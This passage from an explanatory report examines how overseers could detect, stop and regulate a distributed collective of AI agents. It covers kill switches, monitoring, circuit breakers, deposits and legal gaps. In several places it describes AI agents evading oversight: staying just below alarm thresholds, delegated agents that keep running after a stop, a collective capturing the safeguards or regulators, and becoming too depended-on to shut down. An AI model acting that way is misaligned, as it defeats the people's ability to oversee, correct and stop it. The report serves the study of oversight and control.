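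An overseer could also look for signs in a map of which agents trade or share information with each other. Most of these links would last only as long as a job. But 12 agents out of 1,000 might exchange most of their messages with one another for months, while their jobs changed from tax returns to software to travel. Tomašev and colleagues call such a stable, busy cluster a possible "intelligence core".

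Many stable clusters would be harmless, such as a payroll company's agents that talk to the same banks for years. A cluster would deserve more attention if its problem-solving ability suddenly jumped while it was gaining resources and coordinating more closely. Even then, overseers might lose track of it and repeatedly mistake it for a new group, because agents can be deleted, restarted or copied, and can create agents of their own.

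Proving that no member could do a task alone would also be expensive. Testing 1,000 agents on one task in each of 50 fields, with 64 attempts per task, would take 3.2 million trials. Overseers could save money by testing only the strongest agents, but they might miss a specialist that could do the task alone.

### Work that continues after a stop

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure in which someone terminates the agent in charge, but the agents it launched keep running, unseen and unsupervised.

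Suppose a regulator orders a company to stop an agent that is buying up a scarce medicine, and the company shuts it down at noon. By then the agent has asked three other agents to find suppliers, each of those has asked three more, and so on through four levels, for a total of 120 agents. If the record of one of the first three hand-overs is missing, the company can't trace 40 of them, and they may keep placing orders all afternoon.

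Agents are much easier to stop when they all run inside one program. *Sema Code* (2026) presents a system for coding agents in which a single signal can stop the main agent and all its helpers. The helpers can't launch helpers of their own, so delegation never goes beyond one level. A patchwork AGI would probably need much longer chains of delegation, and a stop signal would have to pass through every company in the chain.

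Even when a stop succeeds, the supervisor may be unable to confirm it. Han and Boyle distinguish between a control that works and one that the supervisor has good reason to trust. If the records might have left out a delegation, the supervisor can't be sure that every agent has stopped.

Stopping the agents also doesn't undo what they have done. The medicine orders would still exist, and somebody would have to cancel them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, that duty belongs to whoever controls the environment the agent runs in, which may be the company using the agent, the platform provider or both.

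### Many hands

When many people contribute to a harmful result, it can be impossible to find one who is responsible for it. Tomašev and colleagues expect this "problem of many hands" with AI agents too. For example, an investigator might ask why thousands of people in one region can't get home insurance. One company's agent collected the data, another estimated the flood risk, a third set a limit on losses, and a fourth sent the refusals. Each owner can show that its agent worked as intended. Nobody decided to stop insuring the region, so there is no single decision-maker the investigator can order to change course.

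Company law offers a partial answer, because a court can hold a firm liable without working out which employee was at fault. Tomašev and colleagues think the law could treat a collective of agents similarly. But unlike a firm, which has a register, an address and a bank account, a loose network may have no agreed list of members, so a court would first have to decide who belonged to it.

Even finding out whose agents are involved can take time. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

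People can also fail to act even when any of them could. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator at a station in Massachusetts in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. Anyone could have pressed the button without permission or special knowledge, but someone who noticed a dangerous network of agents might need both to stop it.

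Perez also used two language models to classify reported incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. That figure may be too high for AI problems in general, because a system that somebody stops early may do too little harm to be reported. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, people mostly lacked the legal authority or an institution to act in cases of economic harm, and mostly lacked the technical means in cases involving agents. A collective of agents that damaged a market could present both problems.

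### Alarms and reviewers

An overseer with too many agents to watch may set a threshold that triggers an inspection, such as a group using more than 20% of a market's computing power. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to adjust their behaviour to stay just below such thresholds. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less informative once someone has a reason to aim for it.

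A market of AI agents could learn to avoid setting off alarms without any agent planning it. If a company loses a day's business every time an alarm goes off, it will change whatever seemed to trigger the alarm, and its rivals will copy the change. After a few months there may be far fewer alarms but just as much danger, so an overseer who judged the market by its alarms would wrongly conclude that it had become safer.

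Checking every transaction by hand isn't realistic. A reviewer who spends a minute on each one can check 480 in an eight-hour day, so a market with a million transactions a day would need more than 2,000 reviewers. If reviewers checked a random 1% instead, they would have only about a 5% chance of checking any part of a harmful scheme made up of five transactions, and that part might look innocent on its own. A hostile collective could make review even harder by flooding or manipulating the reviewers.

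AI can do much of the checking. In August 2026 OpenAI was using automated classifiers to inspect a model's activity at every token it produced and pass possible problems to AI investigators, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. The system added about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitored. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggested a serious security violation and staff could not rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the work.

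A response could therefore meet both targets and still take an hour. At the message board's average rate in July, agents would have exchanged roughly 600 messages and files in that time. OpenAI could see all the activity it was checking, whereas an overseer of a network that crossed company boundaries would first have to obtain records of the activity.

### When people depend on the system

Market success also makes the system harder to stop or correct, because more people depend on it and would lose something if it stopped. In Han and Boyle's conditions, this dependence raises u, the amount of service that has to continue, which rules out more of the available interventions.

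It also raises the standard of evidence. Suppose overseers think there is a probability p that a collective will cause damage H, and that shutting it down would cost C. If they simply compare expected costs, they should shut it down when:

p > C / H

If the collective could cause $1 billion in damage and shutting it down would cost $20 million, overseers can justify a shutdown if they think the chance of that damage is just over 2%. Years later, hospitals and benefit offices may rely on the collective, and a shutdown may cost $500 million. The overseers would then have to think the chance is more than 50%, although the collective is as dangerous as before.

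*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how a whole society could become this dependent. It argues that institutions have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Companies need workers, whose wages make up about 60% of US economic output, and governments need the taxes those workers pay. Workers can strike and consumers can boycott, but both threats become weaker if AI does the work and people earn a smaller share of the income.

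Like Gwern, Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies into letting AI make more of the decisions. In their scenario, governments adopt AI to run their offices more cheaply and to keep up with other countries. As AI does more of the work, tax revenue comes increasingly from AI profits instead of wages. They compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. A government in that position would have strong financial and practical reasons to keep the AI running, even if no AI system had ever tried to gain power.

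Their argument depends on AI continuing to improve and spread for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this type assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long recession, a public backlash or a technical obstacle could leave people with more influence than the argument implies.

A hospital could depend on AI without depending on one particular collective. If AI work becomes a commodity, as Genewein and colleagues expect, the hospital could switch to another supplier, and shutting down the collective would do much less harm. The hospital would lose that option if the collective had already driven out its competitors, so how hard the collective is to stop depends partly on how much competition remains. A collective could be hard to stop even if it made no profit. The giant firm in Imas and colleagues' model earns nothing beyond its costs, but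 its customers would still suffer if it closed.

A profitable collective would have further protection. It could rent computing power from several suppliers, so that losing one wouldn't stop its work, and it could pay lawyers to challenge a regulator's order. People might also defend it without being paid to. Its owners would want to keep their income and its staff their jobs, and its customers might believe the regulator had made a mistake.

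Money can also influence the overseers. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which used its economic power for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes. Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might take control of the central systems that would enforce the rules of an agent market, and disable the safeguards or turn them against others.

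The collective could also gain influence over regulators because its agents are convenient to use. A regulator with millions of records to read might use AI agents to summarise them, and the best agents for the job might belong to the collective under investigation. The regulator could then lose its independence without anyone bribing an official.

### Who runs the agents

Overseers have the most control when one company runs all the agents on its own computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, introduced in November 2026, that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

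*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room cuts off a job's access to models. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives it a unique ID. The job sends this ID with each request for model output, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If a monitoring system has ended the job, the software refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room itself fails, every job loses access to the models.

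CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that after a stop, the rest of a job's code may keep running but can't get any more output from the model. The design therefore doesn't rely on the job to shut itself down. A stop also applies to every model working under the same ID, which should help with delegated work if the delegated tasks carry that ID.

The 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automated monitor decides to stop the job. According to CIOL, OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used the system. Control Room covers research and works only on models that run on OpenAI's computers. Separate systems can take down the models that customers use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, which makes it harder for them to act beyond the reach of such controls.

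A company can also withdraw a model from all its customers, but it may not be able to withdraw it from only some of them. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts. Full access didn't return until 1 July. The government was able to stop two of the world's most capable models quickly by contacting one company, but this also cut off people who were using them to defend computer systems. Anthropic argued that other public models had comparable abilities. If so, some of the work that worried the government could have continued on those models.

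Control becomes weaker as the number of operators grows:

| Who runs the agents | What one decision can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| One company, for its own research | All model output for a job | Effects outside the company |
| One company, for its customers | Access to its model | Work that customers move to other models |
| Several companies in one country | Agents at every company that obeys an official order | Agents at companies that act late or miss some of their own |
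| Companies in several countries | Agents within one government's reach | Agents in the other countries |
| Anyone with a downloaded model | Copies on computers that the authorities can find and reach | All other copies |

If ten companies each had a 95% chance of stopping their agents in time, and their failures were independent, the chance that all ten would succeed would be about 60%. A single failure might be enough to keep the work going in a network built to route tasks around missing members, though it might not matter if the remaining agents could do little alone.

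Downloadable models are the hardest to stop or correct, because a developer can't recall copies that other people already have. Han and Boyle note that in open networks no administrator controls every copy or every channel through which agents act. They don't settle how many partial restrictions it would take to control the whole network.

Yet even a downloaded model needs a computer, and a large collective needs many. The tokens used in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would have cost about $6.5 million at public prices. A group of that size currently depends on large data centres, whose owners can see the electricity use and cut off a customer. These owners could therefore stop parts of a collective even if no single switch could stop all of it.

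Falling costs could weaken that control. Genewein and colleagues imagine that almost anyone could launch a run like that one for a few dollars. If costs fell fourfold a year, the same work would cost about $1,600 after six years, and the authorities could no longer expect to find every group of that size by watching the largest data centres.

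## Safeguards proposed for agent markets, and what the law covers

Cutting off a collective's computing power works only after somebody notices the danger, and perhaps only while computing power stays expensive. Tomašev and colleagues want to act earlier, by designing agent markets that make it hard for a dangerous group to form or grow. They expect any single measure to fail at times, so they propose four layers of defence.

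Market design sets the rules on what agents may do, what they pay to do it and who is accountable for them. Before entering the market, each agent must meet a minimum safety standard: it must resist attacks, run inside its own sandbox, keep records that people can audit, and stop when an authorised overseer orders it to. Independent overseers monitor the market, stage mock attacks on groups of agents and investigate incidents. Regulation adds liability, standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power and international agreements.

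These measures bear most directly on a runaway collective:

| Measure | Claim it would block | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gated sandbox | Resistance | Every gate makes the market less useful |
| Barriers between sub-markets | General ability | They also block useful combinations |
| Identities tied to a legal owner | Resistance | Owners can hide behind other companies |
| Deposits that agents can forfeit | Joint action | Rich groups can afford to lose them |
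| Circuit breakers | Market advantage | Slow growth doesn't set them off |
| Detection of tightly linked clusters | Joint action | Many harmless groups look the same |
| Caps on computing power | Market advantage and resistance | Overseers must know which agents belong together |

The market layer also includes tamper-resistant records, reputation scores, limits on each agent's permissions, filters against hostile web content, and contracts that release payment only after software has checked the work.

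### Gates between the market and the world

A completely sealed market would be safest but useless, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest a permeable sandbox, in which the operator defines and monitors every way in or out. An agent that needs a web page requests it through an approved gateway instead of browsing freely. An agent that wants to send a payment or run code on an outside system may need a person's approval first.

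Suppose a travel company uses agents to book hotels. Approving every booking by hand would be slow, so the company asks the operator to exempt payments under $500. A group of agents could then spend $1 million through just over 2,000 payments that nobody checks. The operator could add up the payments only if it knew the same group was making them.

A sandbox also doesn't protect anyone from agents that trade outside it. Companies can already connect their agents over the open internet, so they would need a reason to accept a sandbox's extra checks. That reason could be a legal duty or access to customers they couldn't reach otherwise. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with narrow, easily controlled uses to learn which designs work.

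They would also divide the market internally. For example, an agent that runs code could call an agent that retrieves data only through a slower, monitored gateway. This measure addresses claim 1 most directly, because it makes abilities harder to combine. But customers pay for those combinations. In the financial report example, Agent D runs code on figures that other agents have retrieved, so even that simple job would need the gateway.

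### Owners and deposits

An agent would need a permanent identity that nobody could forge to enter the market. Its owner would create a pair of cryptographic keys, register the public one in a central directory, and prove who they were. The agent would sign its actions with the private key, so anybody could check which agent had acted, and an overseer could find the person or company behind it. Any agents it created would be recorded under the same owner.

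A directory of agents and their owners would have helped in July, when Hugging Face stopped an attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. It would help less against an owner who wanted to hide. One person could register 40 agents through 40 companies, and the directory would list 40 owners. Knowing who owns an agent also doesn't always establish who directs it, since an orchestrator might run a project using agents from a dozen unrelated businesses.

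Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would also have to place a deposit in a locked account. If an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to the victim or to an insurance pool. A deposit deters an agent that is out for profit if:

q × B > G

Here q is the chance that the overseer catches the agent, B is the deposit, and G is what the agent gains by misbehaving. If cheating would bring in $10,000 and the overseer catches one case in five, the deposit must exceed $50,000. An honest agent gets its deposit back and loses only the interest, about $48 a week at 5% a year.

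However, a small company may not have $50,000 to lock up, while a collective that has won much of the market can easily afford it. A measure meant to restrain powerful groups could therefore protect them from new competitors. A group could also give the harmful step to the member with the least to lose, much as coordinators on the OpenAI agents' message board recruited volunteers with little budget left. To counter this, the overseer would have to be able to seize the other members' deposits too, which again requires knowing who is in the group.

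### Charging agents for the costs they impose

Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to pay for harm that falls on everyone else. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, and the usual example is a tax on pollution.

One example is a shared database that many agents search. If one agent fills it with near-duplicates, every other agent's searches become slower and less accurate. To prevent this, the database would compare each new entry with verified ones before accepting it and set a fee based on how much they overlap. An agent would pay a high fee to add an entry that is 95% redundant, and a low fee to add one with new, verifiable information.

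Tomašev and colleagues don't give a formula, but a simple one would be:

fee = c / (1 − s)

Here s is the redundant share of the entry and c is the basic charge. If c is 1 cent, an entry that is 95% redundant costs 20 cents, and one that is 10% redundant costs 1.1 cents. An agent that adds 100,000 entries would pay $20,000 if they were 95% redundant and about $1,100 if they were 10% redundant.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that repetition is sometimes valuable. If two agents independently report that a bridge has closed, the second report adds almost no new information but makes the first more credible. An invented report may overlap with nothing in the database, so this fee would favour it over an honest confirmation unless the database can also check whether entries are true.

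They also suggest tiny taxes on messages between agents to discourage spam. At a tenth of a cent each, the 2.4 million requests that Anthropic's agents sent to a shared queue would have cost $2,400, but the 70,000 messages and files on OpenAI agents' message board would have cost only $70. A tax this small would discourage pointless traffic, but it wouldn't deter a group of agents with a goal worth paying for.

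### Circuit breakers

Fees work gradually, whereas a circuit breaker responds automatically to sudden danger. Stock exchanges already use circuit breakers. In the United States, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% during the day, can pause again if the fall reaches 13%, and stops for the day if it reaches 20%.

In an agent market, the trigger might be a surge in transactions, a burst of newly created tools, or one collective's rapid accumulation of resources. The response would grow with the danger:

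1. The market raises fees for the agents involved, or limits how many requests they can send.
2. If that isn't enough, it applies the same limits to a whole sub-market.
3. In an emergency, it pauses all non-essential activity.
4. Overseers work out what happened and contain any danger before the market fully reopens.

The early steps reduce the harm from mistakes. If a storm causes thousands of agents to rebook flights at once, higher fees for an hour do much less damage than a full pause.

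Circuit breakers are best at stopping fast chain reactions. A collective whose sales grew by 10% a month could gain half a market without a daily jump large enough to trip one. Some members might also trip a breaker deliberately to interrupt a rival's business. Somebody also has to decide which activity is essential enough to continue during a pause, and if hospitals depend on the collective, its work may be included.

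To stop agents from staying just below a trigger, Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping some triggers secret and changing them, as financial auditors do with their checks. But honest businesses then wouldn't know how to avoid a pause.

### Deciding which agents belong together

A cap on computing power would address gradual growth. Tomašev and colleagues suggest taxing excessive accumulation but don't say what share would be excessive.

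Suppose the limit is 20% and five companies each run agents that use 8% of the market's computing power. Each company complies on its own, but if the agents work as one group, they use 40%, twice the limit. The companies may have no common owner, so the overseer would have to infer from the agents' behavior that they are working as a group.

Detection software could look for stable clusters in a map of the agents' dealings, but ordinary business partners also form such clusters. In a hypothetical market with 10,000 clusters, 100 of them dangerous, software that flagged 90% of the dangerous clusters and 5% of the others would give 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones. Only about 15% of its warnings would be correct.

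That may be good enough to justify an inspection, but it is a poor basis for automatic punishment. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the market could automatically quarantine agents whose ability or resources suddenly jump. With these numbers, a quarantine would interrupt 495 harmless groups to stop 90 dangerous ones.

A looser definition of a group would catch more disguised collectives but also more ordinary supply chains. Pricing agents that coordinate without communicating could escape detection under either definition, because the map would show no link between them. Tomašev and colleagues would also look for suspicious price patterns, but that only helps detect collusion over prices.

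### Who controls the controls

Somebody has to run the identities, deposits and circuit breakers, and that operator becomes a new target. Whoever controls the directory of identities could revoke a competitor's identity, freeze its deposit and shut it out of the market within minutes. A collective that captured the directory could therefore use the safeguards against its competitors and wouldn't need to resist them.

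Spreading the power among several bodies would make capture harder. For example, revoking an identity might require the agreement of three out of five independent regulators. If a collective had a 10% chance of capturing each one, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 0.9% chance of capturing at least three. The chances wouldn't be independent if all five regulators relied on the same AI model for advice. Three regulators would also take longer to agree than one would take to decide, which matters in an emergency.

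Tomašev and colleagues do not resolve this tension. They say the governors must remain accountable and incorruptible, and that this will take both technical and social solutions.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Parts of this system exist, but mostly separately. Interoperability has advanced furthest, through MCP and A2A. Identity is less advanced, because even a signed A2A agent card doesn't prove who legally owns the agent.

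Official standards are at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on AI agent standards in February 2026 and sought comments on how organisations should identify agents and control their access. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would go further by having NIST write guidelines on tracking agents, verifying their builders and monitoring their actions, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Two members of Congress announced the bill in September, after the Hugging Face attack. Unlike most AI legislation, it covers agents as well as the models they run on.

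Simulated trials of agent markets, such as Magentic Marketplace and Vending-Bench, test how agents buy and sell, but not whether deposits, caps or circuit breakers could contain a group of agents trying to defeat those safeguards.

The strongest monitoring covers individual companies. OpenAI can inspect its own models' activity and halt its research jobs, but it can't follow work that passes to another company's agents. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A patchwork AGI might form among the developers' customers, whom those auditors won't examine.

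### Laws that count one model at a time

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Developers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

Suppose 200 specialist models each took 10^24 operations to train. Together they took 2 × 10^26, or 20 times the threshold, but each took only a tenth of it. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk after considering factors such as its autonomy, the tools it can use and how many businesses use it. The Commission could therefore designate an important member of a network, such as the model behind its main orchestrator. But it would have to designate the models individually,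 because the Act has no procedure for designating a network.

The Act's other rules depend on how people use an AI system. A network that screened job applicants could face strict requirements even if its models were small. These rules mainly apply to the businesses that supply or use the system, but a network that grew as companies connected their agents might have no single supplier.

Three US proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. None is law, and all three focus on models.

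The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July version, has the clearest published definitions. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The 200 specialists would together exceed that threshold too, but the bill would cover none of them. The regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it. The bill combines the revenue and spending of affiliated companies to measure a developer's size, but it has no similar rule for the computing power used to train models that work together.

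The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also fits the scenario poorly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A collective that bankrupted its competitors over several years might do neither, especially as the bill doesn't count a fall in share value as property damage. If a frontier model worked with smaller ones, the bill could still apply to harm that the frontier model materially contributed to.

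Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. The version she summarized in November would leave stronger state laws in place, but she had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

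Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This could keep a dangerous model out of a network, but a patchwork AGI might form later from models that had each been approved. Nobody would release the network as a product, so there would be no obvious point at which to seek approval for it.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Hashim and colleagues report that under the Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Regulators could also limit how quickly frontier models' abilities grew, or the resources used to develop them. These limits could slow how fast a network's strongest members improve, but a network can also gain abilities when somebody connects existing models in a better way.

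*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlines a law that would include emergency powers to stop dangerous models and is meant to adapt as technology changes. The law's coverage of a group of smaller models would depend on how the final text defines a frontier model. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

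The definitions in a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would exclude the Hugging Face attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing power to train, if the operator had earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The systems would also have to be on offer to outside customers, and incidents during structured testing wouldn't count. The attack began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

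All these thresholds cover a collective of copies much better than a patchwork of specialists. If a thousand agents run on one model above the threshold, its developer has to assess that model. Specialists built separately by small companies could each fall below the thresholds and go unassessed.

US securities law already treats some groups as a single investor. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a public company's voting shares has to disclose it, and investors who agree to act together have to add up their holdings, so ten investors with 1% each can cross the threshold as a group. A similar rule for AI could combine the computing power of agents that work together, if regulators could show that the agents were doing so.

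### Competition law

Competition law has no threshold for computing power, so it can apply to groups of small models. But it applies to businesses, and an agent's conduct matters only because a business is responsible for it.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. If agents from ten companies agreed on minimum prices, the companies could be liable, although courts have little experience with agreements that no person knew about. If the agents learned to match one another's prices without agreeing to, there might be no agreement to punish. Section 1 wouldn't cover agreements among a thousand agents inside one company, because a company can't legally conspire with itself.

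A company violates Section 2 only if it gains or keeps a monopoly through improper conduct, such as blocking rivals' access to customers. A collective that won because it was cheaper and better would be acting legally. So would the giant firm in Imas and colleagues' model, which takes over its market through lower costs alone.

EU law may reach further because it bans the abuse of a dominant position by "one or more" businesses. Several companies can jointly hold that position if they follow a common policy, even without a formal agreement. Courts have asked whether the companies can observe one another, punish any that deviate from the policy, and ignore pressure from competitors and customers. AI agents that track every price and respond within seconds might easily meet the first two conditions. Regulators would still have to prove abuse, since dominance alone is legal.

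They would also have to be quick. The European Commission opened its case about Google's shopping service in 2010, imposed a fine in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. A collective that doubled its sales every month could take over a market long before such a case ended.

Some newer proposals would limit power before anyone proves it has been abused. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would stop companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). It would also ban overlapping boards, shared ownership stakes and exclusive bundling deals, which could otherwise tie apparently separate companies into one group. These limits would make it harder for a collective to control the computing power its rivals need. But the proposal is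 only a framework, and it doesn't define "AI company".

Under a plan that Wiblin describes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the state could limit how much computing power a company devotes to having AI systems do AI research. The limit would apply to each company separately, so five companies whose agents shared their research might together use five times the limit. The plan is still a set of recommendations to the state legislature.

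### Liability

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that courts hold a collective of agents liable as they do a company. To allow this, the law would need to specify who belonged to the collective, what money it had and who could receive a court order on its behalf. An agent market could supply much of this through its directory and deposits.

Treating the collective as a company could also protect its owners, because shareholders usually don't have to pay a company's debts. If a collective held $1 million and caused $50 million of damage, its victims could be left $49 million short while the owners kept the profits they had already taken out.

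The law could instead make each owner responsible for the full amount. A victim could collect the $50 million from any owner able to pay, and that owner could try to recover shares from the others. This would give owners a strong reason to check which other agents their own agents work with. But it could ruin a small business whose agent had only supplied exchange rates, so courts would need to distinguish members of a collective from its ordinary suppliers.

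The EU is about to apply a version of this rule. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and lets a victim claim the full loss from any of several liable businesses. If technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume one. The directive sets no minimum model size, so it could cover harm from many small models together. But only individuals can claim, for losses such as injury, damaged property or destroyed data, so a company that a collective had driven out of business could not claim.

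In the United States, California law has since January 2026 stopped companies that develop or use AI from defending themselves in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that another company's agent was to blame, which could be a strong defence when a job has passed through dozens of agents. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but a victim might still have to work out whose model had acted.

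### Insurance

Tomašev and colleagues would require agents to carry insurance, with higher premiums for riskier jobs. An agent that summarises public reports might pay very little, while one that moves money between banks would pay much more. Insurers could refuse to cover agents that lack adequate safeguards, which would keep them out of the market.

Another proposal is for licensed private auditors and insurers to compete to check whether agents meet public safety goals. Competition might lower costs, but companies could choose the least demanding auditor. To prevent this for frontier models, the July FRONTIER Act would require auditors to be independent of the AI industry, and they could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe.

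Insurance works best when losses are unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss in a given year. The insurer will pay an average of $10 million a year. If the agents fail independently, it will almost never pay more than $20 million in a year. If they all share one fault and fail together, each year it has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve.

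If different specialist agents all depend on one orchestrator, a single failure could affect every policy that covers them, as it could with a thousand copies of one agent. An insurer could check for this by asking each customer which outside agents it relies on. The insurer might also learn from the answers that hundreds of apparently separate businesses belong to the same collective.
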